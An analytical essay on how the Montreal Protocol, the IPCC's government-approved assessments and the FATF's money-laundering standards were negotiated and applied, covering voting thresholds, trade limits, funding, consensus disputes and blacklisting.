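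About two weeks after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica announced high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over North America, Europe, China and Japan had fallen between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and halons were to blame for the hole. Had governments waited six months, they could have signed with much stronger evidence. But they could not have known this in 1987, and nobody could have removed the CFCs released in the meantime, some of which stay in the air for a century or more. Visible damage was also a poor guide to when to act, because chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level without any apparent effect before ozone there suddenly collapsed.

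### Who signed and how much they used

More than sixty countries came to the Montreal meeting. Over half of them were developing countries, which had taken little part in the earlier talks. The signature table in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British edition of the treaty, shows that 24 states and the EEC signed on the first day. By the end of 1988, 29 states and the EEC had ratified or otherwise joined.

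The first countries to join the Montreal Protocol were a minority of the world's states but used most of its CFCs. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) lists how much CFC and halon the EEC and nineteen other countries consumed in 1986, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. The total is about 1.15 million tonnes. The first-day signatories account for roughly three quarters of it, if all EEC members are counted, and the parties at the end of 1988 account for almost 88%. The list leaves out many smaller consumers, so both groups' shares of the world total were probably somewhat lower.

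### Clauses that let a few begin

The protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven ratifying parties accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. Because so few parties were needed, indifferent governments could not delay the treaty by failing to ratify it. The consumption threshold was much harder to meet. On the OECD's figures, the United States used 32% of the total and the EEC 30%. If either had stayed out, all the other countries the OECD listed would together have only just passed two thirds. Only the United States and the EEC therefore had something close to a veto.

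This arrangement protected both of them, because neither had any obligations until the other was almost certainly bound as well. Neither would have to close factories while the other expanded its own. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) explains more generally that a country may lose by making a cut alone but can gain from the same cut if enough others make it too. Unlike a consensus rule, the Montreal threshold gave the power to block the treaty only to those whose absence would have ruined it.

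The treaty restricted trade with states that had not joined. From January 1990, parties could not import CFCs or halons from such a state unless they found that it was following the rules anyway. They later extended the import ban to goods containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The treaty also required them to study a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have covered many electronics.

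Another clause gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country with no imports made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party, its consumption would now count as 100 tonnes instead of 80. It would have to cut use at home, lose the sale or persuade the buyer to join.

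The threat of a trade ban on goods made with CFCs may have helped persuade South Korea to join the treaty, although the parties never imposed the ban. South Korea's factories supplied 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But in 1989 it also exported electronics worth $13.5 billion, and the possible ban threatened its sales in America and Europe. It joined in 1992. The following year the parties dropped the proposed ban because their technical advisers had found that detecting traces of CFCs would cost far more than it was worth. The OECD adds that Korea had other reasons to join, including help with new technology and the example of multinational companies that were already giving up CFCs.

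The trade limits also became stronger as membership grew, because each new party shrank the market open to non-members. Barrett thinks non-members believed the parties would enforce the limits because doing so was in the parties' own interest. If production merely moved to non-members, the parties would lose the industry without any benefit to the ozone layer.

### What India and China held out for

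Developing countries could delay each step by ten years as long as their use of the controlled chemicals stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. India and China did not think this was enough. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The two governments pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. They may also have seen less to gain, since the extra skin cancer would mainly affect people with light skin.

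In 1986 India and China together used only about 4% of the ozone-depleting chemicals counted in the OECD's list. Their bargaining power came from what they might use later. They had about two billion people, nearly 40% of the world's population. If each person used the permitted 0.3 kilograms, the two countries would consume some 600,000 tonnes a year, far more than the United States did in 1986. Millions of their households would soon be able to afford a refrigerator, and the two countries would still need money for new factories after a ten-year delay.

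India and China said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In London in 1990, after hard bargaining, the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of the treaty, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. The OECD puts the fund at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. Sunstein gives an initial figure of $400 million, without a breakdown. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that approves projects. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other.

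India and China then joined, and by September 1997 the protocol had 163 parties. The British treaty record lists about twenty developing countries that had already joined by the end of 1989, including Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Thailand and Venezuela. The OECD therefore understates the effect of the original clauses when it says that very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the London meeting. The grace period and the trade limits, perhaps helped by the expectation of money, were evidently enough for many smaller consumers, while India and China wanted a firm promise of payment.

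Barrett argues that the payments and the trade limits depended on each other. The payments ensured that a poor country lost nothing by joining, and the trade limits penalized it for staying out. He also thinks the penalties were legitimate because every party had a voice in the process that produced them. This claim fits the treaty as revised in London better than the original, which the main producers and consumers had largely settled among themselves.

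At this stage, broad membership mainly secured a commitment to stop later rather than immediate cuts. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption almost doubled in China and nearly tripled in India, which the treaty allowed. The fund was also slow to pay out in its first years.

### Faster cuts after 1987

The negotiators expected the first targets to be wrong. From 1990 the parties had to review the controls at least every four years on the basis of reports by expert panels. In 1989 the first meeting of the parties endorsed four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Governments choose the panel members and set the questions, but the treaty does not provide for governments to approve the wording of the reports.

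Engineers from industry sit on the technology panel with people who regulate the industries or set their standards. The engineers know whether a factory can do without a chemical, which atmospheric scientists generally do not. Barrett sees two further advantages. The companies that must carry out a new target are likely to support it if their own people have judged it feasible. And once firms see that a workable substitute leads to a ban on the old chemical, they have a reason to look for the next substitute.

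Companies may exaggerate the difficulty of replacing CFCs or promote their own products, as European producers had done before 1987. It helped that the buyers of CFCs had different interests from the makers. In 1989 DuPont expected that by 2000 other fluorine-based chemicals, the kind it knew how to make, would replace 39% of CFC use, and entirely different methods would replace 32%. By 1993 it had changed those estimates to 26% and 49%. Electronics firms had found that they could clean circuit boards with water or a citrus extract, or redesign production so that the boards needed less cleaning, which a panel drawn only from CFC makers might well have missed.

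Governments could still do less than the experts thought possible. In 1997 the technology panel saw no significant technical or economic obstacle to stricter controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide, and thought developed and developing countries could follow the same timetable. After a heated debate, the parties set deadlines of 2005 for developed countries and 2015 for developing ones.

For chemicals that the treaty already covers, the parties can tighten the schedule by an "adjustment". They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of the parties voting can decide, provided they account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after official notification, and no parliament has to ratify it.

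In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably still weakens the holdouts that Buchanan and Tullock described. The 1987 text also made the 50% cut automatic unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, so a reluctant state would have needed a large majority to delay the cut.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By September 1997, when the protocol had 163 parties, only 116 had ratified the London amendment and 72 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen amendment. By contrast, the adjustments agreed in Copenhagen became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, according to a United Nations handbook.

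| Step | Who took part | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First talks on controls (1981) to Vienna Convention (March 1985) | Negotiating governments | About 4 years |
| Vienna Convention: signature to entry into force (September 1988) | Ratifying states | 42 months |
| Formal talks on a protocol (December 1986) to signature (September 1987) | Over 60 countries at the final meeting | 9 months |
| Montreal Protocol: signature to entry into force (January 1989) | 29 states and the EEC | 15 months |
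| London amendment: agreement (1990) to entry into force (August 1992) | Ratifying states | About 2 years |
| Adjustment: notification to entry into force | All parties, without ratification | 6 months |

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, was in force, so slow ratification of the convention did not delay negotiation of the protocol. The cuts then came much faster than planned. The protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In London the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in Copenhagen they moved the date to the end of 1995, with a few exemptions. World consumption of CFCs and halons had already fallen by about 60% by 1993. In 2016 the parties amended the protocol to phase down HFCs, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully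 Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a primer by the advocacy group IGSD, estimates that phasing down HFCs will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, mostly through that amendment.

It is hard to say whether the evidence or commercial interest changed the EEC's position. Its members had urged a policy of "wait and learn", and after the findings of 1988 they pressed for complete elimination, as governments that had really been waiting to learn would do. But at about the same time, ICI had recognized that it could make money from substitutes.

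### Whether ozone was simply an easy case

Skeptics reply that governments could hardly have failed. A few companies made most CFCs and were also best placed to make the replacements. Consumers could give up spray cans without much hardship. Above all, the United States would have gained by acting alone. Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates of American costs and benefits from an earlier book by Barrett.

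| Billions of 1985 dollars | All parties carry out the treaty | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

By these figures, every dollar the United States spent would return about 65 dollars' worth of benefits even if no other country did anything. The United States therefore had reason to act alone, whereas in the usual account of a shared resource, a treaty is necessary because each state would rather wait for the others to bear the cost of protecting it. A treaty that requires cuts a state would gain from making alone has little depth, however large those cuts are.

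The estimated benefits are uncertain because they depend on forecasts of skin cancer up to 2165, the monetary value placed on a life, and a low discount rate for future harm. The costs are also disputed. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, put the cost of a complete American phase-out at $44.5 to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. The treaty originally required only a 50% cut, so the estimates are not directly comparable. But even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the estimated benefit of acting alone, so the benefits would still exceed the costs if both estimates contained large errors.

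The same projections show the limits of acting alone. Without controls, the ozone layer would shrink by 15.7% by 2050 and by 50% by 2100. If only the United States cut its use, the losses would be 10.4% and 49%. With the treaty, they would be 1.9% and 1.2%. Cuts by the United States alone would have delayed the damage, but by the end of the century growing use elsewhere would have cancelled nearly all of their effect. About $2.2 trillion of the benefit to Americans depended on what other countries did.

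The case for cuts was weaker for many of those countries. The EEC had wanted only a freeze, and developing countries did not expect cuts to pay for themselves. DuPont warned that unless participation was as broad as possible, production would move to states that had not signed. Barrett accepts that conditions were "unusually favorable" but maintains that the treaty's design "made a huge difference". He points to features that directly addressed this problem, including permanent limits, controls on consumption as well as production, and the combination of payments and trade limits.

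Statistical work has not settled how much the treaty added. Sunstein cites research by Murdoch and Sandler showing that many countries reduced CFCs before the protocol took effect and by more than it required. This suggests that they were following their own interests, though some may have acted early because they expected the treaty. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* concludes the opposite. It estimates how CFC production rose with national income when each country managed its own emissions, and compares that path with the one the treaty set. The whole gap is an effect of the treaty only if production would have kept rising with income after scientists found the ozone hole and companies found substitutes, and some of the gap would surely have arisen without the treaty.

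The favorable conditions explain the American cuts well and the later European ones fairly well, but they explain much less well why South Korea gave up a growing industry, or why India and China accepted an end date for chemicals they had hardly begun to use. The treaty's design probably mattered most in those three countries, although the low cost of the remedy helped there too. The fund's first three years cost $240 million, shared among all the donor countries. If the replacement technology had been many times more expensive, rich states would have found it harder to make the same offer, and a threat to cut off trade would have been less credible.

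## Climate change: an assessment that every government approves line by line

Governments approve the wording of the main findings on climate change, which they did not do for the ozone panels' reports, and they have more to argue about. The main greenhouse gas, carbon dioxide, comes from burning coal, oil and gas. In 1988 no industry could sell a cheap replacement for these fuels, whereas chemical companies could soon sell one for CFCs. A sentence about who emits how much, or how fast emissions must fall, could therefore be used to argue for very expensive policies.

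The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, written to advise the designers of a similar body on drug-resistant infections, recounts that the IPCC's first mandate was broader than its present one and included possible responses to climate change and even elements of a future treaty. After the IPCC's first report, in 1990, the UN General Assembly gave the treaty negotiations to a separate committee. Since then, scientists have supplied the evidence and governments have approved the summaries, while the same governments have decided policy in another forum, often through different officials.

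### From an outline to an approved summary

A cycle begins when member governments elect a bureau of about 40 experts and decide which reports they want. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and mitigation, meaning ways to reduce emissions. In a step called scoping, experts and governments work out what each report should cover, and governments then approve the outline.

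Governments, observer organizations and the bureau nominate authors. Bureau members choose from the nominees, and governments approve the final lists. The authors receive no pay from the panel. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), their drafts go through three reviews, the first by experts, the second by experts and governments, and the third by governments alone.

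Delegates then meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors can refuse changes that the full report does not support. Where the panel cannot reach consensus, it explains the differing views and, on request, records them. People in other fields have borrowed this procedure or would like to. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from it.

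The authors' power to refuse does not let them make governments keep a finding in the summary, even when the full report supports it, because omitting a finding does not contradict the report.

The panel completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so the interval has grown from five years to nine. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors. The cycle also produced three special reports on narrower subjects. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, puts each of the last two cycles at about six and a half years, so the length depends on where the count starts and stops.

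The line-by-line meeting usually takes only a week or two of this time for each report. Governments take far longer at the start. In the seventh cycle they elected the panel's leaders in July 2023 and approved the outlines of the three main reports around the beginning of March 2025. The authors first met in December 2025, 29 months after the election. The first report is due in about May 2028, which gives them another 29 months to write it and take it through review and approval. Some of the early period would have been needed under any procedure, since somebody has to plan the reports and find the authors. But a panel would save more time by settling outlines faster than by dropping the final approval.

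### Berlin, 2014: figures that governments removed

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the fifth assessment's report on mitigation. Figures in the draft grouped emissions by country income level and showed that upper-middle-income countries, including China, accounted for most of the recent growth.

The 1992 climate convention sorts countries differently, giving extra duties to a fixed list of developed states and lighter ones to all others. Several governments outside the list feared that a grouping by present income would be used to argue for giving them new duties at the Paris talks the following year. Delegates could not agree on any grouping, so they removed the figures.

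Some of the scientists involved disagreed in the journal *Science* about what had gone wrong. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi regretted the loss and wanted better ways of sorting countries (*Getting serious about categorizing countries*, 2014). Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha stressed that the choice of categories is political (*Political implications of data presentation*, 2014). Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the working group, and Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and governments to navigators (*Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values*, 2014).

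The choice of categories does affect which countries a chart draws attention to. A chart of recent emissions growth by income group draws attention to China, while a chart of total emissions per person since 1850 draws attention to the United States and Europe. Both can be accurate, and delegates could have printed them side by side. Instead they left out every grouping, which withheld from ministers information they plainly needed.

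Stavins (2014) wrote in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* that delegates also refused to approve the text on international cooperation until almost 75% of it was removed. He had helped to lead the chapter on which the text was based, and he thought the delegates were protecting their positions in the treaty talks.

Governments reached agreement on the Berlin summary partly by deleting figures they disputed. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, this made the summary more legitimate but less relevant. The damage was limited because the figures stayed in the full report and its technical summary, which governments do not edit line by line. The deletion also did not preserve the old division between countries, since the Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for a national plan from every party, rich or poor.

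### Katowice, 2018: four governments that would not "welcome" a report

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they asked the panel for a special report on global warming of 1.5°C, and they approved its summary in South Korea in October 2018. According to the report, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and to net zero around 2050 to hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

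Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted a text that "welcomed" the report. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The talks also work by consensus, so those four governments were able to block the text.

The American government explained that welcoming the report would imply endorsing it. It had already said in October, when the panel accepted the report, that acceptance did not mean the United States endorsed the findings. A government that lets a text pass in this way has had its chance to influence the wording and can still decline to endorse the findings elsewhere.

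This counts against the idea that governments accept findings they helped to approve, since the four were already familiar with the discussion. Hughes reports that at an approval session in 1995, observers saw an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, interacting with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to slow the meeting. Industry and environmental groups had been allowed to speak during line-by-line approval, but the panel then restricted the practice.

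The case is weaker evidence than it may seem. Four governments are a small share of nearly 200, and they blocked a word of approval but did not get the talks to adopt a rival account of the science. Before the conference ended, it adopted a decision that welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it. Buck and colleagues write that governments in the treaty talks do not usually question the view of climate science that the panel has approved. This acceptance does not oblige anyone to act on the findings, but it is useful because negotiators can argue about money and emissions without first arguing about whether the planet is warming.

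### Whether consensus makes findings too cautious

A text that everybody must accept may leave too much out. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the panel's search for agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from unlikely but very harmful ones.

Oppenheimer and colleagues used sea level as their main example. The fourth assessment, in 2007, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the last decade of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because existing models could not reproduce it. The report stated this omission, but the numbers became better known than the explanation. The previous assessment's range had gone up to 88 centimeters, so a reader could easily conclude that the danger had shrunk, when in fact scientists had become less sure about the ice.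 Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted the panel to give more room to extreme possibilities and to disagreement among experts.

*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared earlier predictions with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated at least some important changes more often than they had exaggerated them. The paper attributes this to the habits of the profession. Scientists value restraint and skepticism, and a dramatic claim that turns out wrong hurts them more than a mild one.

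If Brysse and colleagues are right, scientists introduce much of the caution before any diplomat sees the draft. The ozone case suggests the same, since the 1987 models missed ozone losses that had already happened, even though no government had negotiated their predictions line by line.

The two kinds of consensus therefore probably affect the assessment differently. Authors who must agree on a number tend to leave out what they cannot yet model, while delegates who must agree on a summary remove what is politically awkward. In Berlin, nobody thought the emissions data that delegates removed were too uncertain to print. Dropping government approval would help with the political omissions but do little about the scientific ones. Neither paper is enough to determine exactly how large the bias is, since both rely on selected examples and a forecast can also prove too low by chance.

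### What governments gain by taking part

The case for approval is that governments learn from the work and come to see the result as partly their own. To comment on a draft, a ministry has to find people who understand it, ask other departments for their views and settle on a national position. Hughes describes this as a way of spreading the findings before publication. A participant in one of her discussions with researchers used the word "ownership", as do Cash and colleagues.

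The panel's first chairman made a similar argument when developing countries objected to the first report. He said that many of them did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had no part, and asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" The panel created a trust fund to pay for travel by delegates and authors from these countries.

Far fewer governments take part in the panel's work than belong to it. Of the 195 members, about 120 attend its sessions, and research that Hughes cites has consistently found only about 40 active in decisions and in the approval of texts. If governments come to see a report as their own by working on it, only about a fifth of the members get the full benefit. Many of the others are poor countries that have no national climate assessment and depend on the panel's. When approval sessions have run late,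 some delegates whose travel the trust fund paid for have had to fly home before the end. The imbalance starts earlier, with the nomination of authors. For the fourth assessment, more than 90% of developed countries' contact offices nominated authors, but only half of developing countries' did.

The ownership argument is plausible for a government that does the work and has no strong reason to dislike the result. For the least active members, it is mostly a hope. The example of the four governments in Katowice suggests that taking part will not win over an active member with a strong enough interest in opposing the result.

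### Where the years went

The panel was quick at first, finishing its first report two years after its founding. Governments signed the climate convention two years after that. The ozone talks had taken about six years to get from the first discussion of controls to the Montreal Protocol. The US Senate approved the climate convention unanimously, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal.

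The convention was easier to agree on because it required little. Developed countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but this was not a binding limit. The delay came when governments tried to agree on deeper commitments.

| Step | Who took part | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the IPCC (1988) to first report (1990) | Scientists and member governments | About 2 years |
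| First report to climate convention (1992) | Governments in a separate negotiating committee | About 2 years |
| Convention to Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Parties to the convention | About 5 years |
| Kyoto Protocol: adoption to entry into force (2005) | Ratifying states | About 7 years |
| Kyoto Protocol to Paris Agreement (2015) | Parties to the convention | 18 years |

The panel did not delay these negotiations. It completed its second assessment two years before Kyoto and its fifth a year before Paris. Climate negotiators therefore had a finished assessment, whereas the British ministers who put off a decision on acid rain in 1984 could cite a study still in progress.

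The consensus rule in the treaty talks is partly to blame. The parties have never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance, so a few states can hold up a decision that nearly all the others want. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten a schedule by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but the climate talks have no similar rule. Carbon Brief quotes Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, who thinks the parties are unlikely to give up consensus, or near consensus.

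A voting rule would not have removed the largest obstacle, though. The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions only for developed countries. President Clinton signed it in 1998, the Senate opposed it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Opponents objected mainly that it did not require China and India to cut emissions. No conference vote could have made the United States ratify, because rules like Montreal's bind only states that have already agreed to them, and states agree more readily when the cuts are cheap. The consensus rule probably weakened the agreements and lengthened the meetings, but the cost of replacing fossil fuels seems a better explanation for most of the delay after 1992.

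### Three years of argument over ten months

The panel's timetable came to matter more after the Paris Agreement created the global stocktake, which uses panel reports as a formal input. The stocktake reviews countries' collective progress every five years and is meant to inform their next national plans. The first ended in 2023, and the second is due to end at a climate summit in late 2028.

The stocktake takes place every five years, but an assessment takes six or more. The panel considered this mismatch as early as 2017, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, a group of nongovernmental organizations. The panel could have shortened its cycle to five years, lengthened it to ten with an update halfway, or kept it at seven and written special reports for the stocktake. The group that studied these options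 could not agree on one.

In January 2024 governments began to argue over when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. They did not agree then or at any of the next five sessions. The one in Hangzhou, China, closed more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). At the last of the five, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed the options to four timetables before the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting.

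| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under all four options, the physical science report would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, but the other two reports would not. The dispute is about whether those two will be out before the summit at the end of that year. The last report would come out ten months later under the slowest option than under the fastest. Governments have argued about this for almost three years, while the authors have kept writing.

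Both sides include richer and poorer countries. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three reports by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya were among those that resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific quality and let more countries take part. India said that it was concerned about the participation of scientists from developing countries, and that the panel's work goes beyond serving one review. Saudi Arabia objected to a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group".

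The case for more time has some merit. The panel selected the authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedules would give them about three years for all three reports, and small ministries would have to review several long drafts almost at once. But the least developed countries and the small islands, which have some of the smallest ministries, wanted the faster schedule. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing all three reports by April 2028. And Saudi Arabia and Russia, which sell a great deal of oil and gas, would benefit if the stocktake went ahead without a new report on how to reduce emissions.

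Sometimes Skea, rather than the objectors, put off the discussion. He left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the panel's March 2026 meeting in Bangkok because he saw no sign that governments would change their positions. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia, Kenya and others demanded that it go back on. Saudi Arabia warned that further delay could leave the panel without a budget, and that had happened by October.

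The consensus rule also affected what the panel recorded about the quarrel. At the Bangkok meeting, Germany and France wanted the minutes to name the countries behind each position. Saudi Arabia opposed counting the speakers on each side, and India argued that the number of speakers does not matter in a body that works by consensus. Governments could not agree on how to record the positions either, and put off approving the minutes of three earlier sessions.

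By then the timetable had become tied to the budget, because some governments thought that certain budget proposals favored one schedule over another. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have paid for its daily work or for meetings of authors. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments held an emergency meeting online from 1 to 3 December and agreed on a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and time differences would make it hard for them to join. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to.

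The governments again put off deciding on the timetable, this time to a session in Singapore in March 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session reports that Skea said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the states that wanted a later date for the reports on impacts and mitigation have already got it, though the panel never agreed to it. Delegates who cannot agree on a sentence can delete it or record a dissent, but failing to agree on a deadline has the same effect as choosing the later date.

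### The United States stays away

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from the panel and the climate convention, along with 64 other bodies. His memorandum, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation and funding as far as the law permits. Leaving the convention requires a year's written notice. The panel has no procedure for leaving, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a government that wants to leave stops attending.

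The United States missed the panel's Hangzhou session in early 2025, the first it had missed since 1988, and then the Lima session that October. It nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and paid nothing in 2025. Over the panel's history it had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions, some $67 million, more than four times as much as the European Union, the next largest direct contributor.

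The United States was one of the four governments that had refused to welcome the 1.5°C report, but in its absence the panel still could not agree on a timetable at either session. The loss of American money was more obvious. The trust fund, which pays for the travel of the poorer members, was already spending more than it received in March 2026. Both sides of the timetable dispute say they want those members to participate.

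American scientists are still taking part. Other organizations nominated them, and the three main reports have 55 authors who work at institutions in the United States. Universities and charities are helping to pay for their travel. If the government stays away until the reports are finished, it will have no say over the wording of summaries that draw on evidence American experts helped to supply, and a later administration will have to decide how much that matters.

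## Money laundering: rules written by a small group and applied worldwide

A group with sixteen founding members decided what banks everywhere should do about money laundering, and most governments had no say, whereas any of the IPCC's 195 member governments can object to a sentence in its summaries. Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money, for example by passing drug profits through companies and bank accounts until they look like ordinary income. Launderers can move their money to whichever country has the weakest controls, so strict rules in only a few countries do little good. The founders therefore needed other states to follow the rules too.

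### Nine months to write the rules

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989. They invited Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland to join, and the European Commission was the sixteenth member. No developing country took part, nor did any of the small island financial centers that the FATF later blacklisted. The members were not entirely like-minded, since Switzerland and Luxembourg were famous for bank secrecy.

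The task force began with a one-year mandate to study how states were fighting the laundering of drug profits. According to FATF's *Annual Report 1990* (1990), one working group dealt with statistics and laundering methods, another with legal questions, and a third with cooperation between administrations and financial authorities. By April 1990 they had produced an analysis of how laundering works, a survey of existing treaties and national programs, and forty recommendations for governments. The same sixteen members supplied the evidence, approved the findings and decided on the recommendations.

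The small membership may not explain this speed, because the formal talks on the Montreal Protocol also took nine months, with over sixty countries at the final meeting. The recommendations were not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify them.

For the next ten years the FATF relied mostly on persuasion. Members evaluated one another and studied new laundering methods. Archival records show that they explicitly rejected a blacklist, but they changed their minds in 2000.

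| Step | Who took part | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Founding (July 1989) to forty recommendations (April 1990) | 16 members | 9 months |
| Recommendations to first blacklist (June 2000) | FATF members | About 10 years |
| First blacklist to endorsement by the IMF and World Bank (2002) | Two bodies with nearly worldwide membership | About 2 years |
| First blacklist to removal of the last country (October 2006) | FATF members and 23 listed countries | 6 years and 4 months |

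### The first blacklist

The FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* describes how the first blacklist worked. In February 2000 the FATF set out its review procedure, and members then chose which non-members to examine, based on their own experience. Officials from member governments collected each country's laws, compared them with 25 criteria and wrote a draft report. The country could comment on the draft and discuss it face to face, but only FATF members adopted the final text. They examined 47 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001 and listed 23 of them. The first fifteen, named in June 2000, included Nauru, Niue, Panama, Israel and Russia.

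Money Laundering Bulletin's *Not so non-co-operative now* reports that seven of the fifteen had already passed laws to satisfy the FATF by 5 October 2000, but the FATF kept all fifteen on the list because it wanted evidence that the new systems worked. Some countries also faced other pressures. Nauru complied reluctantly after its listing, but it also faced a separate embargo by the United States.

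After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the G7 wanted the FATF's recommendations, which now also covered terrorist financing, to become the international standard. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) could help because nearly every state belongs to it, but its directors had reservations about the blacklist. In July 2002 the IMF's board said that any assessments it joined had to be compatible with the "uniform, voluntary, and cooperative" nature of its own reviews. BFSB's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2002) reports that the IMF's condition was that the FATF not start another round of blacklisting, at least during a twelve-month trial of joint assessments. The article comes from the financial services industry of the Bahamas, one of the first countries listed.

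The FATF's secretary then said that it would add no new names to its blacklist. The IMF and the World Bank endorsed the recommendations in 2002 and, with the FATF and its regional partners, assessed 41 jurisdictions over the following year, according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice*. The FATF thus stopped blacklisting more countries, at least for a time, and gained the support of two bodies to which the listed countries belonged.

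Hülsse (2008), in *Even clubs can't do without legitimacy*, asks why the FATF suspended its blacklist, a form of coercion that had greatly improved compliance. The suspension is puzzling because a club whose rules have little claim to legitimacy should have to rely on payments or coercion. He concludes that even a club needs some legitimacy, and the IMF's condition supports him. But the FATF had begun a new listing process by 2007 and strengthened it in 2009. The need for legitimacy seems to have changed how the FATF used coercion without ending it.

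### From an evaluation to a bank's decision

Nearly every country now belongs either to the FATF or to one of nine regional bodies committed to its standards. Together they cover more than 200 jurisdictions, but only about 40 are FATF members. A team of experts first checks a country's laws against the recommendations, then visits to see how well the system works. The country can discuss the draft report but cannot veto the findings.

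The evaluators rate a country on each of the forty recommendations and on eleven "immediate outcomes", which cover results such as whether the authorities actually prosecute launderers. The FATF's page *high risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists the ratings that lead to a further review. A country qualifies if it has twenty or more poor ratings on the recommendations, or three or more on a short list of particularly important ones. It also qualifies if it scores "low" on six outcomes, or "low" or "moderate" on at least nine, with at least two of them "low".

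Staying outside the system does not protect a country from review. The FATF can review any country that refuses to join a regional body or holds up publication of its evaluation. A member or regional body can also nominate a country for review because of a specific risk.

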